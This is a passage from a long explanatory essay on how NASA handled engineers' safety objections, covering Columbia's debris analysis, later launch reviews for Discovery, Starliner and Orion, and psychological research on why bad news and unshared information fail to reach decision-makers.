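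The engineers heard that they would have to show a "mandatory need", and most of them could not tell investigators what that meant. They had to show that the damage was dangerous before they could get the pictures they needed to find out whether it was. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)", but didn't send it because he didn't want to jump the chain of command. On 23 January the team discussed adding a slide about the pictures to its presentation, but eventually dropped the idea.

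NASA did not test Ham's belief that nothing could be done until after the accident, when the Board asked it to. It judged a makeshift repair in orbit high-risk, but a rescue "challenging but feasible". Technicians working around the clock could have had the shuttle Atlantis ready by 10 February, and Columbia's crew could have made their supplies last until the 15th. Everything would have had to go right, and Atlantis would have faced the same danger from foam. NASA would also have needed to be certain of the damage before 22 January, the day it withdrew the request. A rescue therefore probably depended on acting on Page's request of 17 January.

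### What the Crater analysis could show

Boeing's engineers estimated the damage to the tiles with Crater, a formula for the depth $p$ to which debris would penetrate a tile:

$$p=\frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\,d\,\rho_P^{0.27}\,(V-V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

$L$, $d$ and $\rho_P$ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. $V$ is the part of the debris's speed directed straight into the tile, and $V^*$ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. $S_T$ and $\rho_T$ are the tile's strength and density. Engineers had checked the formula against tests with small pieces of ice and foam. They had never tested large ones, because they did not believe anything large could hit the shuttle.

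| Property of the debris | Range checked for Crater | Columbia's foam, as analysed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The foam's speed, density and proportions were within range, but its volume was 400 times that of the largest test piece. During the flight, the engineers thought it might be 640 times. For debris of a given shape, the formula makes depth proportional to diameter, and this foam's diameter was three times the upper limit.

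Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this because the formula ignored the dense, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile, and because in tests it had predicted deeper holes than the debris actually made. But nobody had shown that the dense layer would stop something this big. The second reason was worse, because the tests had shown only that Crater overestimated the damage from small debris. For debris this large, nobody knew how far off its prediction might be or in which direction.

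The engineers analysed the leading edge even less thoroughly. They used a similar formula, based on tests with ice in 1984, which indicated that debris hitting at more than 15 degrees would go through a panel. One of the possible strikes they considered hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. They reasoned that foam, being less dense than ice, would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees, which raised the limit just enough to cover that strike. Some were uncomfortable with this, but nobody did any further analysis of the panels, one of which the foam had broken.

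The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about applying it to this foam. Boeing had just moved the work from California to Houston, and he did not consult the more experienced analysts in California.

### From forty minutes to three

The Debris Assessment Team presented its results to McCormack at 7 a.m. on 24 January. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The briefing took about 40 minutes, even though the engineers had shortened it. They stressed that they didn't know where the foam had hit and that it was far larger than anything in Crater's database. They concluded that the analysis, though limited, did not show a safety-of-flight issue.

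An hour later McCormack summarised this for the Mission Management Team in about three minutes, without the slides. Earlier in the meeting Phil Engelauf, from the flight directors' office, had reported telling the crew that there were "no concerns". McCormack described Crater as the engineers' "official evaluation tool". He said that one case was unfinished, there might be significant tile damage, and the thermal analysis did not indicate a burn-through. He also mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size, where it hit and at what angle.

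So the managers heard that the inputs were uncertain, but not that nobody had tested Crater on debris anything like this size, or that it had first predicted a hole right through the tile. Ham summed up the analysis as "no safety of flight, no issue for this mission". The engineers' failure to show a danger had become a statement that there was none. Schomburg agreed, and Ham repeated his view for the people listening by telephone, who couldn't hear him. She asked for questions, and nobody had any. The official minutes did not mention the foam strike.

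The managers met five times during the 16-day flight, although the programme's rules required them to meet every day. Spaceflight Now found that they talked at length about temperatures in a research module and the shuttle's landing weight, but never put the foam at the top of the agenda or debated it.

On 27 January McCormack reported that the last case, a strike on the landing-gear door, also showed no burn-through. Rocha had asked McCormack to correct Ham's impression that the work was already complete, but by then Rocha accepted the result himself. That day a manager asked a group of engineers whether they agreed that there was no safety-of-flight issue. They all agreed, though most of the shuttle's structural engineers still wanted pictures. At the last meeting, which the Board dates to 31 January and Spaceflight Now to the 30th, the foam came up only because Ham wanted to get the astronauts'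 film of the tank soon after landing.

### Were the slides to blame?

The Board devoted a page of its report to one of Boeing's slides and to a critique of it by Tufte, whose work on the Challenger charts appears in the previous section. The slide was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A manager could easily take this to mean that the damage estimate was on the safe side, but Tufte pointed out that it referred to the choice of test models. The most important fact, that the foam was 1,920 cubic inches and the test pieces only 3, was at the bottom, under five other levels of headings and bullet points. Tufte suggested the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead. He also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly", with meanings ranging from a detectable effect in a test to damage that would kill everyone aboard.

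His reading of the slide is convincing, but the slide probably had little effect on the decision. McCormack didn't show it to the Mission Management Team, though Tufte notes that copies also went round by email. The engineers had explained the main uncertainties aloud at the earlier briefing, and Ham had dismissed the strike as a factor in the flight three days before that. A clearer slide would also have relied on the same untested formula. This suggests that the slides were a symptom of managers wanting a short answer and engineers being used to giving them one.

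The Board called NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers "an illustration of the problematic methods of technical communication". The Board's investigators had repeatedly asked NASA for information and received slides instead of reports. The Board contrasted this with the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which does not accept slides in place of written technical work. A written report might have made it harder for the engineers to skip over Crater's limits and easier for a manager to check them, but no manager asked for one.

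### What the two accidents had in common

Before Challenger's last flight, Thiokol formally recommended against launching, and NASA's managers had to argue against that recommendation in front of about 30 people. Columbia's engineers mainly objected that they could not judge the damage without pictures, but this objection never came up for decision. Ham only had to ask who had a requirement for pictures, and didn't have to rebut the objection at a meeting or explain why she rejected it. This kind of failure is harder to see from the minutes, since they record no disagreement.

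The Mission Management Team's meetings in 2003 were close to ritual reviews, because no evidence likely to reach them could have changed the outcome. This was partly because the chair had stopped the effort to get images of the wing. The team would surely have acted on a picture of a hole in it. In 1988, when cameras showed debris hitting Atlantis, mission control had the crew inspect the shuttle the next day.

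The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave the organisational causes as much weight as the foam. As before Challenger, NASA had relied on past success instead of testing, and concerns had failed to reach the people in charge. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission had called for an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA set one up without that authority, and safety staff still depended for funding on the programmes they were supposed to check. They attended the meetings about the foam but hardly spoke. O'Connor, who had challenged the slides in October, left the shuttle's managers to decide whether to seek pictures.

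The Board also found that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof", as Boisjoly said had happened the night before Challenger's launch. Engineers had to prove that Columbia was in danger, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. The Board imagined a manager making the opposite demand: "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed." The engineers could not have proved this with Crater, and would have had to ask for pictures of the wing.

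## Did NASA's reviews work better after Columbia?

After the Columbia accident, NASA tried to give engineers a way to object that did not depend on the managers whose launches those objections might delay. Several hard decisions tested the new arrangements over the next two decades, and NASA sided with the doubters in some cases and overruled them in others.

### New routes for an objection

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority independent of the shuttle programme, with control over technical requirements and waivers. Before Challenger, Mulloy waived his own launch constraint six times. Under the reform, engineers and safety officials with technical authority answer to the agency's chief engineer and chief of safety. A programme manager who wants an exception therefore has to persuade somebody who isn't responsible for the schedule.

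NASA also founded an Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 to provide second opinions. It is not part of any programme, and according to *Purpose, Principles, and Challenges of the NASA Engineering and Safety Center*, its work includes bringing "alternative technical opinions" to senior management. NASA's *A Look Back* reports more than 850 assessments in the center's first 15 years.

The third reform was a formal route for dissent. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* says a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or file a Dissenting Opinion, which goes to the next level of management. An engineer like Rocha, who had held back during Columbia's flight, now had an official way to take an objection above a manager. But the guidance also warns that a Dissenting Opinion is "a big deal", so milder doubts may go unrecorded.

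These reforms made objections more likely to reach senior managers, who could still overrule them.

### Discovery in 2006: two votes against

On the first shuttle flight after Columbia, in July 2005, a one-pound piece of foam broke off a wind deflector on the fuel tank. NASA removed the deflectors before the next flight, STS-121, but kept 37 smaller foam structures called ice-frost ramps, which covered metal brackets on the tank. Engineers had found that cracks could form under this foam. The heaviest piece of ramp foam known to have come off in flight weighed about a tenth of a pound. In computer models, a piece twice as heavy could break away and, at the worst time and place, do catastrophic damage.

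NASA rated this risk "probable/catastrophic". *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) explains that the rating meant such damage was probable over about 100 flights with the same ramps. No shuttle had flown with a system in that category before. Engineers had tried a new ramp design, but Spaceflight Now reported that a large chunk of it blew off in a wind tunnel, so managers went back to the old one.

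The readiness review in June 2006 lasted two days and filled a room for about 250 people. In the final poll, O'Connor, still NASA's head of safety, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, were both "no-go". In *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (2006), they said that NASA should redesign the ramps before flying. A propulsion engineering group drawn from three NASA centres also considered the risk unacceptable, according to *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006).

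NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch and gave his reasons at a press conference the same day, recorded in SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006). He did not believe the word "probable", because the shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps and they had never caused a loss. If foam did damage Discovery, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station until another shuttle came. He accepted that NASA might lose the vehicle, in which case he would want to end the shuttle programme. But the shuttle was due to retire in 2010, and waiting would leave less time to finish the station.

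The argument from 114 flights resembles the one Smelser had made about foam before Columbia, and it is nearly as weak. Suppose "probable" means an even chance of at least one disaster in 100 flights, or about 0.7% per flight. The chance of 114 flights without a disaster would then be

$$0.5^{114/100}\approx 45\%$$

so the record hardly contradicts the engineers' rating. Griffin was on firmer ground when he said that a disaster was not probable over the 16 or so flights that remained. On the same assumption, the chance of one was about 10%. He also admitted that the models predicted worse foam loss than NASA had seen, and he took this as a "red flag" that engineers didn't fully understand the problem.

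One strength of the format was that it showed on paper who had objected and who had accepted the risk. O'Connor and Scolese wrote by hand on the flight's readiness certificate that they were no-go, but added that they would not block the launch because the crew had a refuge. Hale, who had tried to get pictures of Columbia's wing and now ran the shuttle programme, said that before the accident people with doubts would have voiced them only in the hallway.

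The appeal process was less impressive. A dissent would normally have gone to a second review at a higher level, but Griffin was that higher level, and he had already accepted the risk at the first review. O'Connor saw no point in appealing, so nobody new considered the question. The refuge also had a flaw, because a rescue shuttle would have flown with the same ramps. O'Connor agreed that launching one would be a hard decision.

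Discovery flew in July, but its safe landing is almost no evidence of who was right. O'Connor and Scolese were objecting to a small chance of a very large loss, and at a 0.7% risk the shuttle would return safely more than 99 times in 100.

### Discovery in 2009: not ready yet

In November 2008 a fragment broke off a valve that controlled the flow of hydrogen gas from one of the shuttle Endeavour's engines to the fuel tank. The other valves compensated and the flight ended safely, but on a later flight a loose fragment might puncture a hydrogen line. Only twelve flight-certified valves existed, and nobody had made new ones for years. Managers wanted to launch the next mission, STS-119, before mid-March to avoid a clash with a Russian flight to the space station.

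*Getting to “Yes”* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013), a case study in NASA's own magazine, describes three readiness reviews. At the first, on 3 February, engineers said they didn't know how likely another break was, or what a fragment would do. The second, on 20 February, lasted nearly fourteen hours, and new test results were still arriving during the meeting. Engineer Gene Grush took a phone call from a test site and learned that its staff had fired the wrong material at the pipes. Grush stood up and told the room that the test fragments had been too soft, so the good results no longer had a safety margin.

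Near the end of the review, its chair, Gerstenmaier, talked about how a delay would affect the station and the shuttle schedule. A few people took this as pressure to approve the flight, while others thought it was necessary background. He then gave each group forty minutes to confer in private. When they came back, the engineering and safety organisations said they did not have good enough grounds to fly, and Discovery stayed on the ground.

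Like the Challenger teleconference, this meeting had incomplete data, schedule pressure, a chair who had views on the question and a private caucus. In 2009, however, the engineers reported their own conclusion after the caucus, and nobody asked them to prove that a valve would break. NASA delayed the launch because the evidence was inconclusive, whereas in 1986 Thiokol had treated inconclusive evidence as a reason to launch.

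The delay also gave engineers time to develop a better way to inspect the valves. Until then, they could find small cracks in a valve only by polishing it, which made it unfit to fly. They had dismissed another technique, which detects cracks with electrical currents, because the probe was too big. After the second review, Charles Bryson, an engineer at Marshall, showed that this technique could work, and colleagues with better equipment refined it. The Engineering and Safety Center's report on the valve, *STS-126 MPS#2 GH2 Flow Control Valve Broken Poppet*, includes a study of how reliably the technique found flaws. Engineers also found that small cracks grew slowly, so a valve that passed inspection should last for one flight. On 6 March the third review approved the launch, and Discovery lifted off on 15 March, 24 days after the launch date set in early February.

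Nobody knows whether a February launch would have gone wrong. Some people at the second review thought the risk was already low enough, and they may have been right. The decision to wait was still good, because a few weeks' delay did little harm and was likely to produce the missing information. On STS-121, by contrast, the objectors wanted a new ramp design, which NASA did not yet know how to make. The 2009 case is the clearest example here of a review whose outcome depended on the evidence, although the account comes from a magazine that NASA publishes to teach its staff good practice.

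### Starliner in 2024: two accounts of the same summer

Boeing's Starliner carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station in June 2024. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a while the capsule could not move forwards. The crew and controllers got four of them working again and docked. NASA and Boeing then spent the summer arguing about whether the two astronauts could safely return in Starliner.

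Ground tests suggested that a Teflon part in Starliner's thrusters swelled when hot and blocked the propellant, but engineers could not say how much use the thrusters would stand before they failed again. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) reports that NASA officials said in mid-August that there was no formal dissent because there was no decision yet to dissent from. The review that would hear any dissents met on 24 August. NASA's representatives unanimously agreed that Starliner should return without its crew, although SpaceNews reported that two senior officials called the decision very close. Boeing voted to bring the crew home in Starliner, according to a Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News, *SpaceX to return Boeing's Starliner astronauts from space next year*. The astronauts stayed on the station until March 2025 and returned in a SpaceX Dragon.

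At first this looked like a success for the reforms. The *Annual Report 2024* (2025) of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that advises NASA and Congress, praised NASA because it "presumed risk, demanding proof that the mission was safe". Panel members had watched some of the reviews. But they complained that it was unclear who had authority over what, citing a Boeing-led meeting that assessed the data before a NASA-led board asked for more analysis.

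NASA's own investigation, published in February 2026, gave a much darker account. It drew on 66 interviews with people from senior managers to line engineers. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes some who felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Some saw optimistic presentations as "lobbying", and one person compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill". The mission's management meetings had no published agenda, so people went to all of them in case one decided the crew's return. One interviewee told the investigators "There was yelling in meetings", although Steve Stich, who managed the programme, had told reporters in 2024 that the debate was tense but not "a yelling screaming kind of meeting".

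These accounts may describe different parts of the summer. The panel was most impressed by the formal reviews and the final choice, while many of the complaints are about the weeks of meetings beforehand. For those weeks the interviews are better evidence, because observers at a formal review can't see who decided not to speak. But the interviews relied on memory and took place after everyone knew the flight had gone badly, and people who had lost arguments had good reason to remember them bitterly.

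The panel later became more critical. In December 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Safety Panel Calls NASA Out for Downplaying the Boeing Starliner Mess*, it found that NASA should have declared a mishap or close call while Starliner was still in orbit, and that without a declaration it was unclear for too long who was responsible for the risk. In *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander on the panel, explains why a declaration mattered. He contrasts NASA's summer of trying to make Starliner safe enough for the crew with treating the capsule as "no-go" from the start, "unless and until" engineers could show that the failures wouldn't recur. The second approach puts the burden of proof on those who want to fly. In February 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and admitted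 that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions.

The decision to launch the crew looks worse than the decision about their return. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights, and the investigators found that NASA accepted the risk of more failures "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". NASA had treated the O-rings and the foam in much the same way. It has said it won't put another crew on Starliner until engineers understand and correct the causes. As of June 2026, the date of the next flight, without a crew, was still uncertain, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

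Starliner landed intact and empty in September 2024. During the descent, a thruster on the crew capsule failed. Only one other thruster could do its job, and the investigators concluded that losing that one too would have killed a crew. The panel said that the failure confirmed "the wisdom of the decision" to return the capsule without a crew, but this thruster was of a different design from the ones NASA had been worried about. The decision would have been just as sound if every thruster had worked, because nobody could say beforehand how long the suspect thrusters would last, and a Dragon was available.

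### Orion's heat shield

In December 2022 Orion, the capsule for NASA's Artemis missions to the Moon, returned from an uncrewed test flight with chunks missing from its heat shield, which is meant to char and wear away gradually. After a two-year investigation, NASA announced that gas had built up inside the shield material and cracked it. The capsule had dipped into the atmosphere, risen and then dipped again. Between the dips, the shield stayed hot enough to keep producing gas, which could not escape. NASA decided to fly the Artemis II crew with the shield it had already built, but to change the capsule's route through the atmosphere.

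An independent team had reviewed the investigation, but *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* notes that the public copy of its report was heavily redacted. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the team, told CNN that this was "a deviant heat shield", but he supported the flight. The flight's most prominent opponent was Charles Camarda, a heat shield researcher who had flown on the first shuttle mission after Columbia. Critics also pointed out in Scientific American that replacing the shield would have delayed the mission further.

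On 8 January 2026 Jared Isaacman, who had become NASA's administrator the month before, brought Camarda and Olivas together with the agency's experts. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, Camarda writes that he expected a technical discussion, but that Isaacman opened by declaring the decision final and Camarda was not allowed to present his case. A friendlier news report, quoted in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*, also says that Isaacman accepted the decision at the outset, and that he hoped the experts would ease the two men's concerns.

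Nothing Camarda said that day was likely to change NASA's decision, so the meeting was a ritual when judged as a review. It may still have been useful for explaining the decision, and few agencies would have given a critic that much access. NASA had made the decision in 2024, and outsiders can't easily tell how open the agency was to evidence then, because so much of the independent report is blacked out. The dissent procedure was little help to Camarda because it is for team members and he had left the agency.

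Artemis II splashed down safely on 10 April 2026. According to Starlust's *Artemis II heat shield vs Artemis I* (2026), NASA's first inspection found less damage than on the earlier flight, and a September article was titled *It turns out that Orion’s much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026). Orion's manager had predicted in National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* that the new route would cause some loss of charred material, but less than before. The result fits that prediction and supports NASA's explanation of the cracks more than a safe landing alone would, but it can't show that the risk was low enough for a crew.

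### Four famous cases

People remember these decisions because somebody objected publicly or because NASA chose to write about them. If worried engineers said nothing at a meeting and the flight then landed safely, that meeting would not be among these cases. The cases show that an objection could reach the top of NASA and sometimes win, but not how often this happened or whether it happened more often than before 2003.

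The safety record doesn't show whether the reviews worked better either. NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions after Columbia without losing a crew. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 missions, including Columbia, the chance of that was about 68%. NASA had also changed the tank and begun inspecting the shuttle in orbit, so any real improvement in safety would not be due to better meetings alone.

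Evidence from elsewhere in the US government is discouraging. *Stifling Dissent*, a review of agencies' dissent channels by the watchdog group POGO, found few public examples in which using these channels had led to a change or a serious rethink. Successful dissents may get less publicity, since an agency that changes its mind has little reason to announce it.

Starliner also looked like a success until investigators asked 66 people what the meetings had been like, which is a reason to be cautious about the other three cases.

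## Why does bad news shrink on its way to the meeting?

Before the Challenger and Columbia shuttle accidents, engineers had worries that never fully reached the managers making the decisions. This can happen without anyone lying, because people at each level choose what is worth passing on, and reports tend to become more favourable as they move up.

### Keeping mum

People are less willing to pass on bad news than good news. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser described this in 1970 as the MUM effect, short for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed their experiment to rule out influences such as fear of the recipient's anger and any reward or punishment the messenger might expect, and to test whether the badness of the news was enough by itself to make people reluctant to share it.

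Researchers have also found that people hold back bad news when they have nothing to fear from delivering it. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities and counted how many came back. People returned more of the cards with good news for the recipient, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 people, participants were most reluctant to give bad news, whether the recipient had contacted them in person, by text or by email. The results fitted a private fear of upsetting the recipient better than a concern about how the messenger would look.

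If that is right, a manager who promises not to punish messengers solves only part of the problem, and engineers may even hold back bad news from a manager they like. These experiments involved minor messages, though, and people at work also have careers to think about.

### Green outside, red inside

Much of the research on bad news at work concerns software projects, whose managers regularly report their progress to executives. Bias in these reports is hard to measure because projects rarely have an independent record of their true state. Many researchers have instead described a fictional troubled project to people and asked whether they would report the trouble, or surveyed managers about their own reports.

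Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, used answers from 56 project managers. Their work grew out of a simulation that separated honest mistakes about a project's state from deliberate bias in the report. The results suggested that, on high-risk projects, managers make about 40% of their status reports too optimistic and 20% too pessimistic. These figures are rough because they rest on what managers and a few experts said rather than on a comparison of reports with projects.

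*The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) draws on interviews with 95 people, most of them involved in nine projects run by agencies of one US state. Each month an oversight board rated each project green for routine, yellow if the agency needed to act, or red if the board itself did. When the study began, eight projects were green and one was yellow. The researchers found misreporting on eight of the nine, so reports on at least seven of the green projects had misled the board in some way.

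Project managers call a project a "watermelon" if it is green in the reports and red underneath. Not all of the following projects were in that much trouble, but some came close. On one, managers met their release dates by leaving out promised functions without saying so in their reports. On another, the agency had paid out half the contractors' budget for a tenth of the promised functions. A supervisor on a third knew that staff could not finish their training by the deadline. A careful auditor could have worked this out from the details in the monthly reports, but the supervisor admitted, "I didn't mark it as a risk factor".

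### Who speaks up

In the experiments that Keil and colleagues review, people's willingness to report trouble depended on factors such as the organisation's attitude to bad news, how urgent the problem was, who was at fault and whether the person reporting could shift the blame. In surveys, people with high career ambitions misreported more, while those who thought their organisation followed its rules strictly misreported less. Anandasivam and Premm surveyed 91 professionals who had worked on government systems and found that biased reporting was more likely on projects that were large, important and short of controls. Reports may therefore be least reliable on the projects where mistakes would have the worst consequences.

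Tight control did not get the state board fuller reports. The board could stop a project's funding, and it questioned managers in public meetings. Many managers found this unfair and unhelpful to their projects, so they told the board as little as they could. One manager said that the public questioning led agencies to "start hiding things". The auditors took the gaps in these reports as signs of incompetence or deceit and asked for more information, which made the managers more evasive.

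In the project with no misreporting, the staff and the auditors had agreed on what the reports should contain. The auditors had still angered the managers by insisting on attending their monthly meetings. One project is weak evidence, but it suggests that close scrutiny need not backfire if people know what they have to report.

Employees also notice what happens to those who speak up. One project manager, whom the auditors considered honest, reportedly told them that his superiors had ordered him to resubmit a year-old plan unchanged. Soon afterwards he lost his reporting duties. Keil and colleagues call this suggestive rather than definitive, but coworkers deciding whether to speak up probably wouldn't wait for proof.

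Speaking up can also be pointless. The same researchers warn in *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that senior executives often ignore the bad news they receive. One of them, Charalambos Iacovou, told Carrier Management (2014) that executives who do this "risk creating a climate of silence". After the $125 million reservation system CONFIRM failed, the senior managers said they were surprised and blamed employees for not telling them sooner. They may have been sincere, but managers who had ignored warnings would also have had good reason to claim surprise.

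Honest reporting seems to go with better results. *The Linkage Between Reporting Quality and Performance in Information Systems Projects* (Iacovou, Smith and Thompson, 2005) found this in two surveys, one of people who sent status reports and one of people who received them. But surveys like these can't show that honest reporting improves results, because managers of healthy projects also have less to hide.

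### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it near 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

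NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. The chance of losing at least two would have been about 39% by the engineers' estimate of the risk per flight, and about one in a million by the managers' estimate.

Feynman (1987) described asking three engineers and a manager at Marshall to write down the chance that an engine failure would cause a flight to fail. The manager, Lovingood, had wanted Aldrich warned on the day before Challenger's launch. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it, and when Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100% confident, then settled on 1 in 100,000.

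It is a good story, but it involves only four people, and engineers did not always agree with each other. Feynman's appendix gives these estimates of the chance of an engine causing a mission to fail:

| Who made the estimate | Chance per flight |
| --- | --- |
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
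| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Rocketdyne's engineers gave an estimate of engine risk closer to management's than to that of Marshall's engineers, so rank doesn't fully explain the differences. NASA never lost a shuttle to an engine failure, but that doesn't show whose estimate was right. Even if engine failures had destroyed a shuttle once every 300 flights on average, there would have been a 64% chance of no such loss in 135 flights.

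Feynman thought NASA's leaders had exaggerated to Congress how cheaply and how often the shuttle would fly, and then preferred not to hear about the engineers' difficulties. He admitted that many people had told him he was wrong and that he could not remember their reasons. He also found that the engineers and managers responsible for the shuttle's flight software communicated well and kept to their standards, which is a problem for this theory because they worked for the same agency and under the same promises to Congress.

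He also found that some information got lost although nobody wanted to hide it. The workers who assembled the boosters in Florida had noticed all kinds of problems and had ideas for fixing them. But they had to report these in writing, and many didn't know how to write a good memo.

### A chain of mostly honest people

A simple illustration shows how much a chain of command can lose even if everyone in it is fairly honest. Suppose a serious warning has to pass through four levels, and people at each level pass it on with probability 0.8. The chance that it reaches the top is

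$$0.8^4\approx 41\%$$

Everyone in this chain could truthfully say they pass on most serious warnings. For 90% of them to reach the top, each level would have to pass on more than 97%. Removing two levels would raise a warning's chance of reaching the top from 41% to 64%. Adding a second, independent route with the same 41% chance would raise it to 65%, which is the argument for reforms like the separate line to the chief engineer that NASA created after the Columbia accident.

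The same numbers show how little the top can learn from silence. Suppose that before 10% of launches somebody at the bottom has spotted a serious problem, and that there are no false alarms. If the top hears nothing, the chance that there is such a problem is still

$$\frac{0.10\times 0.59}{0.10\times 0.59+0.90}\approx 6\%$$

In the model, each level decides independently, but people usually learn from their superiors which news is welcome. If every level in one organisation passes on all warnings and every level in another passes on 60%, the average rate is still 80%, but only 13% of warnings reach the top of the second organisation. The model also leaves out warnings that arrive incomplete, like the one Columbia's managers received without its most worrying details.

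### What only one person in the room knows

Somebody who comes to the meeting knowing about a problem may not mention it. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had students in groups of four choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. They wrote 16 facts about each candidate and made one, Candidate A, the best. In some groups, everyone read all the facts. In others, each member read only some of them, although the four together had them all. This second arrangement is called a hidden profile, because the members have to pool what they know to see which candidate is best. The table shows one way the researchers divided the facts.

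| Candidate | All facts (good, neutral, bad) | Facts each member read (good, neutral, bad) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8, 4, 4 | 2, 4, 4 |
| B | 4, 8, 4 | 4, 5, 1 |
| C | 4, 8, 4 | 1, 8, 1 |

All four members read the same four bad facts about A, but each read a different pair of the good ones. The researchers had told them that the others might know things they didn't. When everyone had all the facts, 83% of 18 groups chose A, compared with 18% of 38 groups when the facts were divided. Talking didn't help. In groups with the division shown in the table, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it.

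Part of the explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If anyone who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four members know will come up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one member knows will come up 30% of the time. People also tend to argue for the choice they already prefer, and most of what the members of these groups had read favoured the wrong one.

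In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) gave groups of three a similar task. The groups spent more time on facts they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Lu and colleagues later combined 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*.

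That figure comes from a situation researchers designed to be difficult. In many real meetings, the facts everyone knows point to the right answer, and the bias does no harm. The students also had no particular responsibilities, whereas a review board knows who is responsible for the thrusters and can ask that person directly.

A review board still has reason to worry, because it brings specialists together for their different knowledge. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. Groups that shared more information performed better, but groups whose members had different knowledge and backgrounds shared less, although they had the most to gain. Groups shared more when their discussions were structured, for example with instructions to go through all the information before deciding.

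Disagreement may help too, though the evidence is mixed. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 groups of three and concluded that dissent improved their decisions. Stasser and Titus had also expected disagreement to help when they divided the facts so that some members favoured candidate B and others candidate C, but those groups did no better. All seven groups that chose the best candidate, A, from divided facts had at least two members who preferred A from the start.

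### Why somebody has to filter

Senior managers can't read about everything that worries their engineers. The managers of one of the state projects sent the auditors "12 pages of issues" without tracking any of them, and the auditors called the reports inadequate. A complete list can hide a serious problem almost as well as a short one, as the supervisor with the impossible training schedule showed.

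Suppose engineers raise 200 concerns in a month, of which five are serious. As before, each of four levels passes on 80% of the serious concerns, but it also passes on half of the trivial ones. About 14 concerns reach the top, and two of them are serious. The managers there can look into all 14 properly, which they couldn't have done with 200. But they never hear about the other three serious concerns, and unless somebody keeps a list of what each level dropped, they can't check how well the filter works.

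Overly pessimistic reports also do harm. Snow and colleagues estimate that about one in five reports on high-risk projects makes things look worse than the manager believes they are. A manager might do this to get more money or time, or to look good when the project turns out better than expected. If such reports are common, executives will start to discount bad news even when it is true.

Distrust can also make a project look worse than it is. On the most troubled of the state projects, auditors asked a manager whether he had a schedule for which counties would get the new system next. He knew the order but not the dates. He didn't trust the auditors and wanted to tell them as little as possible, so he said no. Soon the head of the agency heard that the project had no schedule.

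## Why can a good story outweigh better evidence?

Even when all the evidence reaches a meeting, the people there usually make sense of it through a story, meaning an account that links selected facts into a coherent sequence of causes, whether or not it is true. The story among Columbia's managers was that foam had hit the shuttle many times before and had only ever damaged the tiles, which technicians would repair after landing. Psychologists have found several ways in which such a story can persuade people more than the evidence behind it should.

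### One trial in four versions

A jury's task is much like a review board's. There is a lot of evidence, it arrives out of order and with gaps, and one item often means little without the others. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, propose that jurors build a story of what happened and then choose the verdict that fits it best. In this "story model", jurors base their decision on the story rather than on the evidence itself.

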